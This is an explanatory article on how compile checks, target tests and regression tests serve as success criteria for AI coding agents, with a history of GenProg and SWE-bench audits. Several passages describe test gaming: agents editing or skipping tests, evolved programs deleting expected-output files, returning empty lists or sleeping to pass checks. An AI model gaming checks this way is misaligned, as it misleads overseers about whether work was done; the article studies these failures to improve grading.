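# Compilation, Tests and Regression Checks as Success Criteria for AI Coding Agents

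## What a success criterion for a code change has to establish

A coding agent is an AI system, usually a large language model with access to a file system and a command line, that reads a codebase, edits its files and runs commands until it submits a result. Nobody can review thousands of these results by hand, so a program called the *grader* builds the changed code, runs a set of checks and reports pass or fail. The *success criterion* is the full set of automated conditions that a change must meet to pass. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* summarizes the usual criterion: "does the code run and do the tests pass?"

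People compare agents using scores based on these verdicts. The verdicts are also used in training, where a model receives a reward for each program that passes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys what happens in training when the checker is wrong.

The agent's own report is a poor substitute for a grader. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,750 agent runs in which one model submitted an answer every time but solved 44% of the tasks. Sometimes the agent's own test output already contains evidence against the submission. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed requests. In at least 43 of them, the agent's test output named a test that later failed in grading, and that test was still failing the last time the output mentioned it.

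### A shop with a bug

Suppose a small web shop keeps its code in a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history. Two functions matter here.

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def invoice(total):
    return total + shipping_fee(total)
```

A shop advertises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. A customer who spent exactly 50 euros complains about a 5-euro shipping fee. The code checks the order total with `>` instead of `>=`. An agent receives the complaint and the repository, and proposes a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and add.

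The repository also holds three tests.

```python
def test_small_order():
    assert shipping_fee(20) == 5

def test_large_order():
    assert shipping_fee(80) == 0

def test_invoice():
    assert invoice(20) == 25
```

Each is a *unit test*, which runs one small piece of the program on a chosen input and asserts what the result must be. Together they form the *test suite*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a test into an input, the program, the output and an oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. In the first test the oracle is `== 5`. The 5 came from a programmer's reading of the shop's rule, and if the programmer misread the rule, the test enforces the misreading. All three tests pass with the bug in place because nobody wrote one for an order of exactly 50.

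### What compiling and testing show

Compiling translates source code into a form that a machine can run. It is often part of a longer build, which also fetches libraries and packages the result. A compile check is the easiest condition for a grader to impose, and a change that fails it usually can't run at all.

How much more a successful compilation shows depends on the language. In a statically typed language such as Java, every variable has a type, such as number or text, that is known before the program runs, and the compiler checks that each use fits it. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) treats the type declarations as a small specification that the compiler proves the code meets. The proof also covers code that no test runs. Python does most of this checking only when a line runs. If a patch misspells `total` as `totl`, Python compiles it and the function crashes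 on its first call, whereas Java's compiler would reject the same mistake.

A compiler would not reject `>` in place of `>=`. *The Power of Types* (2024) found that a type checker could detect 4.95% of real-world bugs in programs without type annotations, and 15 to 18% in annotated ones. Tests catch many of the rest. *Comparative Studies of Programming Languages* (2010) says that tests detect a much wider range of errors than type checking, but are less thorough for the errors that both can find.

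The grader reads the outcome of a test run from the run's log or from its exit code, a number that every command returns when it ends. Zero means all tests passed. *SWE-Factory* (2025) compared this rule with a manual reading of 2,085 test reports and found no disagreement. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds that the exit code is informative only if it faithfully reflects the intended assertions, so a grader should also record which tests ran and the result of each. Otherwise a skipped test can look like a passed one.

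A pass means that the program gave the expected outputs on the inputs somebody chose. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) shows how small a sample that can be, using a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Testing can therefore reveal bugs but can't establish that none remain, unless the tester also reasons about the structure of the program. The test suite for the shop's fee function tries only two inputs, although the function has far fewer plausible inputs than Dijkstra's multiplier.

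### Four questions about a patch

A criterion for the shop's patch has four questions to answer.

Does the code build? The compile check covers this.

None of the existing tests checks whether the change does what the customer asked, so the grader needs a new one, `shipping_fee(50) == 0`. This is a *target test*, which fails before the change and must pass after it. It has to fail beforehand because a test that passes on both the broken and the repaired program can't distinguish them. The target test often comes from the programmer who originally fixed the bug, whose change is called the *reference patch*.

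A success criterion has to establish that the program still does what it did before. The three old tests become *regression tests*, which pass before the change and must still pass after it.

A success criterion has to establish that the agent left the checks intact. An agent that can edit the test files can replace `== 5` with `== 0`, delete `test_small_order` or mark it as skipped, and the exit code will still be zero. One precaution is to grade with *hidden tests*, which the agent can't see while it works. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, does this. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model sees neither the target tests nor the regression tests and must pass all of them.

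Five possible patches show which question catches what.

| Patch | Compiles | Target test | Regression tests | Does the intended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total >= 50` | yes | pass | pass | yes |
| `totl >= 50` | in Python, yes | fail | fail | no |
| return 0 for every order | yes | pass | fail | no |
| return 0 for every order, and edit the old tests to match | yes | pass | pass, as edited | no |
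| `total > 49` | yes | pass | pass | no |

The third patch satisfies the customer but makes shipping free on every order, which is the kind of error regression tests exist to catch. The last patch wrongly makes shipping free on an order of 49.50, but it passes every check because no test uses that amount.

Anthropic's guide mentions that Descript judges its video-editing agent by three standards: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well." Compile, target and regression checks address the first two but mostly don't address the third.

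### False acceptance and false rejection

The patch `total > 49` is a *false acceptance*, a change that passes the criterion without doing the intended work. A *false rejection* is a change that does the intended work but fails the criterion. Suppose the shop's own programmer had fixed the bug by defining a constant, `FREE_FROM = 50`, and had written a test file that imports that name. An agent that just uses `>=` also fixes the bug, but the test file crashes because it can't import `FREE_FROM`, and the grader reports failure.

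OpenAI describes a task from the Python tool pylint whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so many valid solutions fail on the import.

Running the code can demonstrate both errors. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) requires a counterexample to confirm a false acceptance, meaning an input on which the passing patch misbehaves, such as 49.50 in the shop example. To show a false rejection, one writes a valid alternative fix and finds that the tests reject it. This is harder, because someone must first establish that the alternative is valid, and a customer's two-line complaint may not contain enough detail to decide.

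Which error is more common depends on the checker and on who built it. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, while checkers that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right ones. Some coding benchmarks are clear exceptions. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 defects found in its own graders, of which 24 were false rejections and two were false acceptances. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. This mistake is easy to make because a failed test looks the same whether the model or the grader is at fault, which is a good reason to measure both false rejections and false acceptances. *RoboBugBench* (2026) criticizes the human review behind SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench, for measuring only false rejections.

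### Joining the conditions with AND

Graders for code changes usually pass a change only if it meets every condition. This rule affects the false-acceptance rate (*a*, the share of wrong changes that pass) differently from the false-rejection rate (*b*, the share of right changes that fail).

A wrong change gets through only if it meets all the conditions, so the combined *a* can't exceed the lowest *a* of any single condition. If the compile check lets through 90% of wrong changes, the regression tests 60% and the target tests 10%, together they let through at most 10%. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 5.4%, but that assumption is optimistic because different checks can miss the same fault. For example, the patch `total > 49` passes both the old tests and the new one because it goes wrong only on orders between 49 and 50 euros, and no test covers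 that range.

A right change, however, fails if any condition wrongly rejects it. In the worst case, each condition rejects different right changes and the false-rejection rates add up. Rates of 1%, 2% and 2% then give a combined *b* of 5%, compared with 4.9% if the errors are independent.

Wu and colleagues state that, for a fixed set of patches and tests that give the same result on every run, requiring patches to pass another test can shrink the set of accepted patches but never add to it. Whether the new rejections are correct depends on whether the added test's expected result is right. The rule no longer applies once the agent works against the enlarged suite, because it will then propose different patches.

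Adding a condition to a success criterion helps most when it catches what the other conditions miss. Wu and colleagues reconstruct an audit of 877 patches that had already passed their benchmark's tests. A broader set of developer tests failed 68 of them, and a comparison with the reference patch on generated inputs flagged 260. Only 45 patches were in both groups, so the two checks together identified 283. The comparison flagged patches for inspection, though, and some of the 260 may be valid alternatives to the reference patch.

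### From error rates to a pass rate

Let *p* be the true success rate, the share of attempts that do the intended work. Right attempts pass at the rate 1 − *b* and wrong ones at the rate *a*, which gives

observed pass rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If half of 1,000 attempts are right (*p* = 0.5), and the grader passes 10% of wrong attempts (*a* = 0.10) and fails 5% of right ones (*b* = 0.05), then 475 of the 500 right attempts pass, along with 50 of the 500 wrong ones. The reported pass rate is 52.5%, close to the true 50%, but 50 of the 525 passes, about 9.5%, are wrong. The pass rate looks more accurate than the individual verdicts because the two kinds of error partly cancel in the total.

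The same grader does worse or better by this measure depending on the agent.

| True success rate | Observed pass rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 48.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 1.2% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers. It shows that the observed rate is too high when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*) and too low when *p* is above that threshold, which is 0.667 in the example. If *a* and *b* are known, one can also solve the formula for *p*: *p* = (observed rate − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

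Measured rates can be much worse than those in the example. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve found that the graders of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, accepted 8.5% of wrong implementations and rejected 24% of correct ones. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and used a language model to decide which implementations were correct, which are both reasons for some caution about the exact numbers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* supports the general picture, estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests check too little. With Datacurve's rates and *p* = 0.5, the formula gives an observed pass rate of 42%, which understates the true rate of 50% even though one in ten passing patches is wrong.

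The share of wrong attempts that pass, *a*, is easily confused with the share of passes that are wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and rejected about one in five of the patches that had previously passed, which is a share of passes. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the stronger tests made no mistakes and the original tests rejected no correct work, then 37.8% of the agent's attempts were wrong. Wrong attempts that the original tests had passed made up 16.6% of all attempts, so *a* is about 44%.

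A grader's false-acceptance rate, *a*, depends on which wrong changes it receives. Datacurve put DeepSWE's rate at 0.3% on patches written by agents. *Veritas* (2026) tested the same benchmark by removing one piece from the reference patch, and 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks. These results can both be correct, because the agents may rarely have left out just that piece. A later agent, or one trained against the grader, may do so more often.

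### Tasks that begin with every test passing

If the complaint about the 50-euro order doesn't already come with a failing test, somebody can write one. The same is true of a request for a new feature, since a test for gift vouchers fails until the shop has them. The change from fail to pass is direct, though partial, evidence that the requested work was done.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to move the shop's code to a newer version of Python, or to tidy up `invoice` without changing what it returns. The first job is a *migration*, which moves a codebase to another language version, framework, platform or build tool while keeping its behaviour. The second is *refactoring*. In both, every test passes before the agent starts and should still pass when it finishes, so all the tests are regression tests. An agent asked to refactor `invoice` passes them all if it changes nothing. An agent asked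 to migrate the code also passes without changing anything if the grader still runs the old version of Python. These tasks therefore need further conditions. *XStack* (2026), a benchmark for migrating machine-learning repositories, requires several for a pass, including a check for cheating.

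## Automated program repair, 2009 to 2018: early evidence that passing tests is not enough

Researchers were using tests to judge machine-written patches long before coding agents existed. The best-known early system is GenProg, which a team at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico introduced in 2009. It takes a C program with a bug and a set of tests, makes many small random changes to the program, and stops when a version passes every test. Researchers call this *generate-and-validate* repair. Although GenProg used no language model or bug report, its success criterion was much the same as the one for the shop's patch: the code must compile, the target test must pass and the regression tests must still pass.

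### How GenProg searched for a patch

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) explains its repair method, GenProg, with a short program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the first number is zero, the program prints the right answer and then loops forever. The target test runs the program on 0 and 55 and passes if it prints 55 and stops. A regression test runs it on 1071 and 1029 and passes if it prints 21.

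1. It runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. Statements that only the target test reaches get a weight of 1, and those that the regression tests also reach get 0.01 or 0. The weight sets how likely GenProg is to change a statement.
2. It creates a population of 40 variants. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replaces one statement with another. GenProg never writes a new statement. Its designers assumed that a program missing a check in one place probably has a similar check somewhere else.
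3. It compiles each variant and runs the tests. A variant earns 1 point for each regression test it passes and 10 for the target test. One that doesn't compile scores zero, which happened to 32% of variants in the experiments.
4. It discards the variants with no points, favours the high scorers among the rest, and combines and mutates them to make the next generation.
5. It stops at the first variant that passes every test, then removes any change that the tests don't require.

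In the example, this process ends with a single added line that makes the program exit after printing the answer. The regression test rules out a cruder variant that just prints the second number and exits, because that variant would print 1029 when the answer is 21.

Weimer and colleagues reported repairs for ten C programs with 63,000 lines in total, at an average of about three minutes each. Three years later, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported fixing 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each. The bugs came from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014). The developers of two similar systems soon reported comparable success. RSRepair, which replaces GenProg's evolutionary search with random search,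 produced patches for all 24 bugs its developers tried, and AE produced patches for 54 of the 105.

All these counts treat a patch that passes the test suite as a repair. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes its method as "using existing test suites to encode both the defect and required functionality". If the suite does encode the required functionality, a patch that passes it must be good.

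Weimer and colleagues reported that some of GenProg's repairs in the 2009 experiments removed functionality. GenProg fixed an infinite loop in `indent`, a program that formats source code, by removing its handling of one style of comment. It fixed a security hole in a Tetris game by no longer reading the player's preference file. When the researchers left out the only test that sent data to a web server, GenProg fixed a security hole in the server by disabling that feature. With the test restored, it found a patch that kept the feature. Weimer and colleagues concluded that users could get a more careful but slower repair by supplying more tests.

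### Plausible patches and correct patches

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the published patches. They call a patch *plausible* if it produces the correct output for every input in the test suite, and *correct* if it eliminates the defect. A plausible patch that isn't correct is a false acceptance by the test suite.

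GenProg's developers released 414 patches for the 55 bugs. Only 110 were plausible, because the other 304 failed tests that GenProg was supposed to have run already. Five of the 110 were correct, and they repaired just two different bugs.

| System | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
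| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 of 105 | 3 |

A patch could fail its own tests and still count as a success because the scripts that graded it checked too little. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, an image library, 73 checked only that the program ended with exit code zero and did not check the image it produced. As a result, GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that gave wrong output.

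The grader for PHP had a different fault. Its test script was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could crash the script. The grader checked only the part of the result that stays at zero after a crash, so it counted the crash as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible. Together, the two faults account for all 304 patches that failed their own tests.

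Repairing the graders would have removed those 304 patches but not the 105 that passed the tests and were still wrong. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches were equivalent to deleting one piece of code or inserting one early exit. Typically, the target test was the only test that used the broken feature, so removing the feature made that test pass without causing any others to fail.

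The web shop's patch that made shipping free on every order would also have passed if no old test had used a small order.

Some of the real deletions were worse. One libtiff patch removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A patch for the compression tool gzip left it unable to decompress non-zero files.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to find out how much of the reported success required more than deletion. Kali removes a statement, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the three earlier systems. Deletion is occasionally the right fix, and for two of Kali's three correct patches the human developer had also just deleted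 an `if` statement. But since Kali did at least as well on the tests as the more elaborate systems, the test results can't show that those systems do more than remove code.

The reanalysis calls for some caution. Long and Rinard, two of its authors, had built competing repair systems, and the team judged correctness by hand. The team also counted 36 of the 105 "bugs" as deliberate changes of behaviour, which a search that only rearranges existing statements is unlikely to reproduce. However, Qi and colleagues supplied a test that exposes the fault in each patch they called wrong, so others can check the verdict by running it. An independent team also found a low rate of correct patches in Java. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) reports the results of running Java versions of GenProg and Kali, along with a third tool, on 224 bugs from the Defects4J collection. The team inspected 42 plausible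 patches and considered only eight clearly correct. That is a better rate than five in 110, though a single analyst judged each patch.

A search is especially likely to find wrong patches that pass the tests because it tries so many candidates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is correct and 1% of the wrong ones pass the tests. About ten wrong patches then pass for each correct one, so a system that stops at the first passing patch will usually stop at a wrong one. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that wrong patches that pass the tests are relatively abundant. It concludes that systems that search no better than chance will need information from outside the test suite.

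### Passing a sorting test with an empty list

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs, including several about automated repair. In one of them, MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order. A better test would also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

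In another project, the researchers kept the expected outputs in text files and scored each program on how closely its output matched them. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the expected-output files when it ran, which left the scoring function nothing to compare against, so it gave perfect scores to that program and all the others in its generation.

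A third group limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computation. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

The empty list passed because the test checked too little, and more sorting tests of the same kind wouldn't have caught it. Deleting the files destroyed the evidence the grader needed, so more expected outputs wouldn't have helped as long as the program under test could delete them. Weimer and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem in 2009, when they recommended running every variant in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine, because a program that removes a temporary file might evolve into one that deletes every file. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers in each case eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the scoring or forbidding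 certain behaviour, but only after they noticed the trick.

The 2009 paper won a Most Influential Paper award at the 2019 International Conference on Software Engineering. Weimer and colleagues titled their retrospective talk there *It does what you say, not what you mean*.

### Overfitting to a good test suite

Flawed graders and thin test suites might explain these failures. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tested generate-and-validate repair under more favorable conditions. Claire Le Goues, who had helped create GenProg, was a co-author.

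The researchers used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. One task was to find the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. The programs were small enough that each task could have two thorough test suites. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements. For the other, the researchers used KLEE, a tool that generates test inputs by analysing a program's code, and added tests by hand until the suite covered every branch of the instructor's solution. They gave one suite to the repair tool and held the other back to check the result.

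A patch *overfits* if it passes the tests that guided its construction but fails other tests of the intended behaviour. The term comes from machine learning, where a model can do well on its training data and badly on new data. GenProg found patches for about 60% of the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests, and RSRepair, then called TrpAutoRepair, found patches for 57%. These patches passed every instructor's test that the tool had received, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. The means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for RSRepair. RSRepair did more damage to programs that were nearly right to begin with, and often left them worse than before.

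Patches did worse on the held-out tests when the researchers gave the tools only a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's tests, although this trend explained only a small part of the variation. The source of the tests mattered much more than the number. Patches built with the generated suite did far worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's suite did on the generated tests. This happened even though the generated suite covered every branch of a correct solution.

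One student's program for the median task shows why. It gave a wrong answer only when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second, and it passed five of the six generated tests and six of the instructor's seven. GenProg used the generated tests to produce a patch that passed all six. The patched program returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. The generated tests didn't catch this error because only one of them, with the inputs 2, 0 and 1, had a second number smaller than the first, and its median was the third number. Given 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returned 8 instead of 6. It passed only five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the original program.

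The students' own final versions also overfitted, failing many of the held-out tests, and the difference between the students and the tools wasn't statistically significant. The students had never seen the instructor's tests, only how many of them each submission passed. So hiding the tests didn't guarantee a correct program, though some students may have misunderstood the assignment.

These were tiny programs written by beginners, and a 75% pass rate on a handful of tests doesn't measure how often patches for real software are correct. The comparison between suites is more informative than the exact percentages because it shows that patches can overfit even when the grader works properly and the tests are thorough by ordinary standards.

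### How repair researchers responded

Qi and colleagues tried to remedy this by strengthening the tests GenProg used. They repaired the graders, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and repeated every run that had produced one. GenProg then produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After the team added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches.

Better tests had eliminated the false acceptances, but they didn't produce the missing repairs. Likewise, GenProg could never pass the web shop's target test along with all three old tests, because the fix needs `>=` and no statement in the program contains it. Even when GenProg can build a correct patch, the tests do little to guide the search towards it. Most of the 105 bugs had just one failing test, so a nearly correct variant usually scores no higher than the original program.

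Automatically generating extra tests ran into a different difficulty, because each test needs an expected result. The unpatched program can provide that result for behaviour that should stay the same, but it gives the wrong answer for behaviour the patch is supposed to change. Generated tests have therefore helped catch patches that break something else, but have done little about patches that only partly fix a bug.

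Smith and colleagues proposed that every evaluation should withhold some tests from the repair tool, including some that exercise the same code as the failing test. They criticized a contemporary evaluation for withholding only tests that never ran the faulty lines, which are the least likely to expose a bad patch. Held-out tests let researchers measure overfitting but don't prevent it. Of two simple attempts to prevent it, reducing patches to their smallest form made no measurable difference, and choosing each output by a vote among several patches for the same bug helped slightly at best.

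Ranking the candidate patches helped more. Since many patches will pass the tests, a system can first try the ones that look most like something a programmer would write. Long and Rinard's first system, SPR, could make a wider range of changes than GenProg. Its candidates included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and for 12 of those bugs the first patch to pass the tests was correct. Their second system, Prophet, learned the features of successful human patches from the histories of open-source projects and used them to rank its candidates. Qi and colleagues credit it with correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs, seven times as many as GenProg but still only about a quarter of the 55 repairs that GenProg's developers had reported in 2012.

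Other researchers replaced random mutation with *semantics-based* repair, which uses the code and the tests to derive the conditions a corrected expression must satisfy, then constructs an expression that meets them. The tests still define what counts as correct. In 2018 Le, Thung and colleagues examined such systems on the student programs and on a second benchmark, Codeflaws, and found that the systems' patches also overfitted. Many patches written by language models a few years later overfitted too.

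## SWE-bench, 2023 to 2025: target tests, regression tests and the wrong patches they passed

GenProg started from a failing test, whereas programmers usually start from a written complaint. Language models made it possible to test machines on that job too. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gave models 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. The model reads a description of the problem and edits the code without seeing the tests that will grade it.

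Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 experiments, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By December 2025, the top system passed 78.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for unfair tests and vague descriptions. Meanwhile, several research teams checked how many of the passing patches were correct.

### From a merged pull request to a task

On GitHub, which hosts these projects, an *issue* is a ticket that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A *pull request* proposes a change to the code, and the project's maintainers *merge* it if they accept it. In well-run projects, fixes usually come with tests, so one merged pull request can supply both a reference patch and a way to check other patches.

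Jimenez and colleagues turned pull requests into tasks in five steps.

1. They collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolve an issue (with a note such as "fixes #24") and change at least one test file. This left 11,407.
2. They split each pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the *test patch*, and everything else became the reference patch.
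3. They restored the repository to its state just before the pull request, and used the text of the issue as the task description. The average description has 195 words, and the average repository has 438,000 lines of code.
4. They installed the old code, applied the test patch and ran the test files it touches. Then they applied the reference patch and ran the same files again.
5. They compared the two logs to sort the tests into target tests and regression tests, and dropped any task that had no target test or that failed to install or run.

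The median task has one target test and 51 regression tests.

Reading the pull request is not a reliable way to draw up the two lists, because a developer may add a new check to an old test, which makes it a target test, or write a new test for something that already worked, which makes it a regression test. Some tests fail both before and after the reference patch, perhaps because they need something that the rebuilt environment lacks. Others pass before it and fail after it. If the grader required either kind to pass, it would reject the reference patch, so it ignores them.

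The first run also reveals some tests that depend on names the solver couldn't know. Jimenez and colleagues discard a task if the old code fails with an error about a missing import or attribute, but this filter misses some cases, including the pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation`.

### How the grader reaches a verdict

The grader starts from a clean copy of the old repository, applies the agent's patch, copies in the pull request's versions of the test files and runs them. The log must then show that every test on both lists passed. A missing test counts as a failure, so an agent gains nothing by deleting a listed test or crashing the run. If the patch doesn't apply cleanly, the grader tries to repair its formatting and scores it zero if that fails.

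The 2023 SWE-bench paper describes applying the test files first and the model's patch second. The reverse order is safer, because the official test files then overwrite any changes the patch made to those files.

Task sphinx-8713 shows the procedure at work. Sphinx generates documentation from comments in Python code, and a setting called `napoleon_use_param` switches between two formats for a function's parameters. A user reported that the section "Other Parameters" stayed in the old format when the setting was on. In simplified form, these are the original code, a model's attempt and the reference patch:

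```python
# original
return old_format(fields)

# the model's patch
return new_format(fields)

# the reference patch
if use_param:
    return new_format(fields)
return old_format(fields)
```

The model was SWE-Llama, which Jimenez and colleagues had trained for the benchmark. It received the issue and the full text of the files that needed editing, but it couldn't run any code. Its patch changed the right function and fixed the problem the user had reported, but it also applied the new format when the setting was off. One of the pull request's tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. The output didn't match, so the patch failed, although it would have passed a test that checked only the reported problem.

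### What the regression tests add

Jimenez and colleagues name six possible outcomes for a patch that applies.

| | All regression tests pass | Some regression tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| All target tests pass | Resolved | Breaking resolved |
| Some target tests pass | Partially resolved | Work in progress |
| No target tests pass | No-op | Regression |

Without the regression tests, a "breaking resolved" patch, which passes the target tests but fails some of the regression tests, would count as a success. Wu and colleagues review a study in which researchers showed a repair system the real target tests while it worked. Some of its patches passed those tests but failed the regression tests that the researchers had held back.

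The same study also used target tests that a language model had written from the issue, on 449 tasks, and the patches overfitted to them, as GenProg's had to its tests. Of the first attempts that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (21.8%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33.0%) failed the hidden tests. After the models revised their patches against the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35.9% for GPT-4o.

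Regression tests protect only behaviour that somebody thought to test, and SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured the effect of skipping the others in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, the audit of 877 passing patches that Wu and colleagues reconstruct. The patches came from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. When the team ran every test file in each repository, except tests of coding style, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. The agents' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average.

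One of the 68 was a patch for django-13279, a task about storing session data in an older format. Django's existing function for reading that format couldn't decode the data the agent's patch wrote. The repository already had a test for that function, in a file that SWE-bench never ran.

Running more tests worsens the problem of *flaky tests*, which can pass and then fail on the same code, for instance because they depend on timing. SWE-bench was built by running the tests once before the reference patch and once after it, so a flaky test can end up on the target or the regression list by chance. A listed test that fails 5% of the time then rejects 5% of the correct patches for that task, because a patch must pass every listed test. Wang and colleagues took each test that had exposed a difference, reran it 20 times with the reference patch in place, and discarded it if its results varied.

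### Reading the passing patches by hand

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined the patches produced by SWE-agent with GPT-4, then the leading open-source system on the full benchmark. Three researchers independently compared 251 passing patches with the reference patches and the issues, and resolved disagreements by discussing them with the rest of the team.

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
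|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments already contained the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.7% |
| Changed different files or functions from the reference patch | 9 | 3.6% |
| Correct, by a different route | 76 | 30.3% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the reference patch | 15 | 6.0% |

The team kept only the 91 patches in the last two rows, which cut the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. Most of that fall came from excluding patches for reasons other than wrong code. The original score counted 286 patches, and the team had set 35 of them aside because the logs didn't confirm that every test had passed. The 82 copied solutions may still fix the bugs, though copying, like remembering a solution from training data, is a reason to doubt that the agent worked out the answer. Some of the copying may not have happened, since Jimenez and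 colleagues keep part of the discussion in a separate field that they didn't show to the models in their own experiments.

The team attributed 78 of the passing patches, or 31.1%, to weak tests, and these are the false acceptances. People identified them by reading the code, and one published example suggests that they sometimes misread it. The task was to let programmers loop backwards through Django's `OrderedSet`, which stores its items as dictionary keys. Aleithan and colleagues marked the agent's patch as incorrect because it reversed only the dictionary's keys, while the reference patch reversed the whole dictionary. In Python, looping backwards over a dictionary gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches appear to do the same thing.

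A patch that edits a different file from the developer's patch isn't necessarily wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in text from the developer's patch, and some changed a different part of the program.

On SWE-bench Verified, the team judged 25 of the same agent's 112 passing patches (22.3%) incorrect or incomplete. The benchmark's screening had looked mainly for tests that reject correct patches, so weak tests could remain. Aleithan and colleagues also built a new set of 548 tasks and removed every issue that gave away its solution. Reviewers still rejected about two thirds of the passing patches, most often for changing the wrong place in the code. Each of the four systems tested passed only 20 to 42 tasks, so the exact share means little.

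### A wrong patch and the test that exposed it

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench. The model first identifies the test file, function and lines that a new test belongs next to, then writes the test. The system runs the new tests on the reference patch and on every agent's patch that had passed the original tests. If the results differ, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

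One of the tasks they found wanting was seaborn-3010. Seaborn draws statistical charts, and its `PolyFit` function fits a curve through a set of points, each with an *x* and a *y*. The issue asked for it to cope with missing values. An agent from IBM submitted a patch that does this, slightly simplified:

```python
xs = data["x"].dropna()
ys = data["y"].dropna()
if len(xs) != len(ys):
    raise ValueError("x and y differ in length")
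```

`dropna` throws out missing values. The original test removed *x* and *y* from the same rows, so both columns shrank by the same amount and the patch passed. The added test removes values from *x* only. In simplified form:

```python
def test_only_x_missing(data):
    data.loc[5:9, "x"] = None
    complete_rows = data.dropna()
    assert fit(data) == fit(complete_rows)
```

The reference patch skips every row that lacks a value and fits the curve to the rest. IBM's patch handles missing data only when the gaps happen to match, and otherwise stops with an error.

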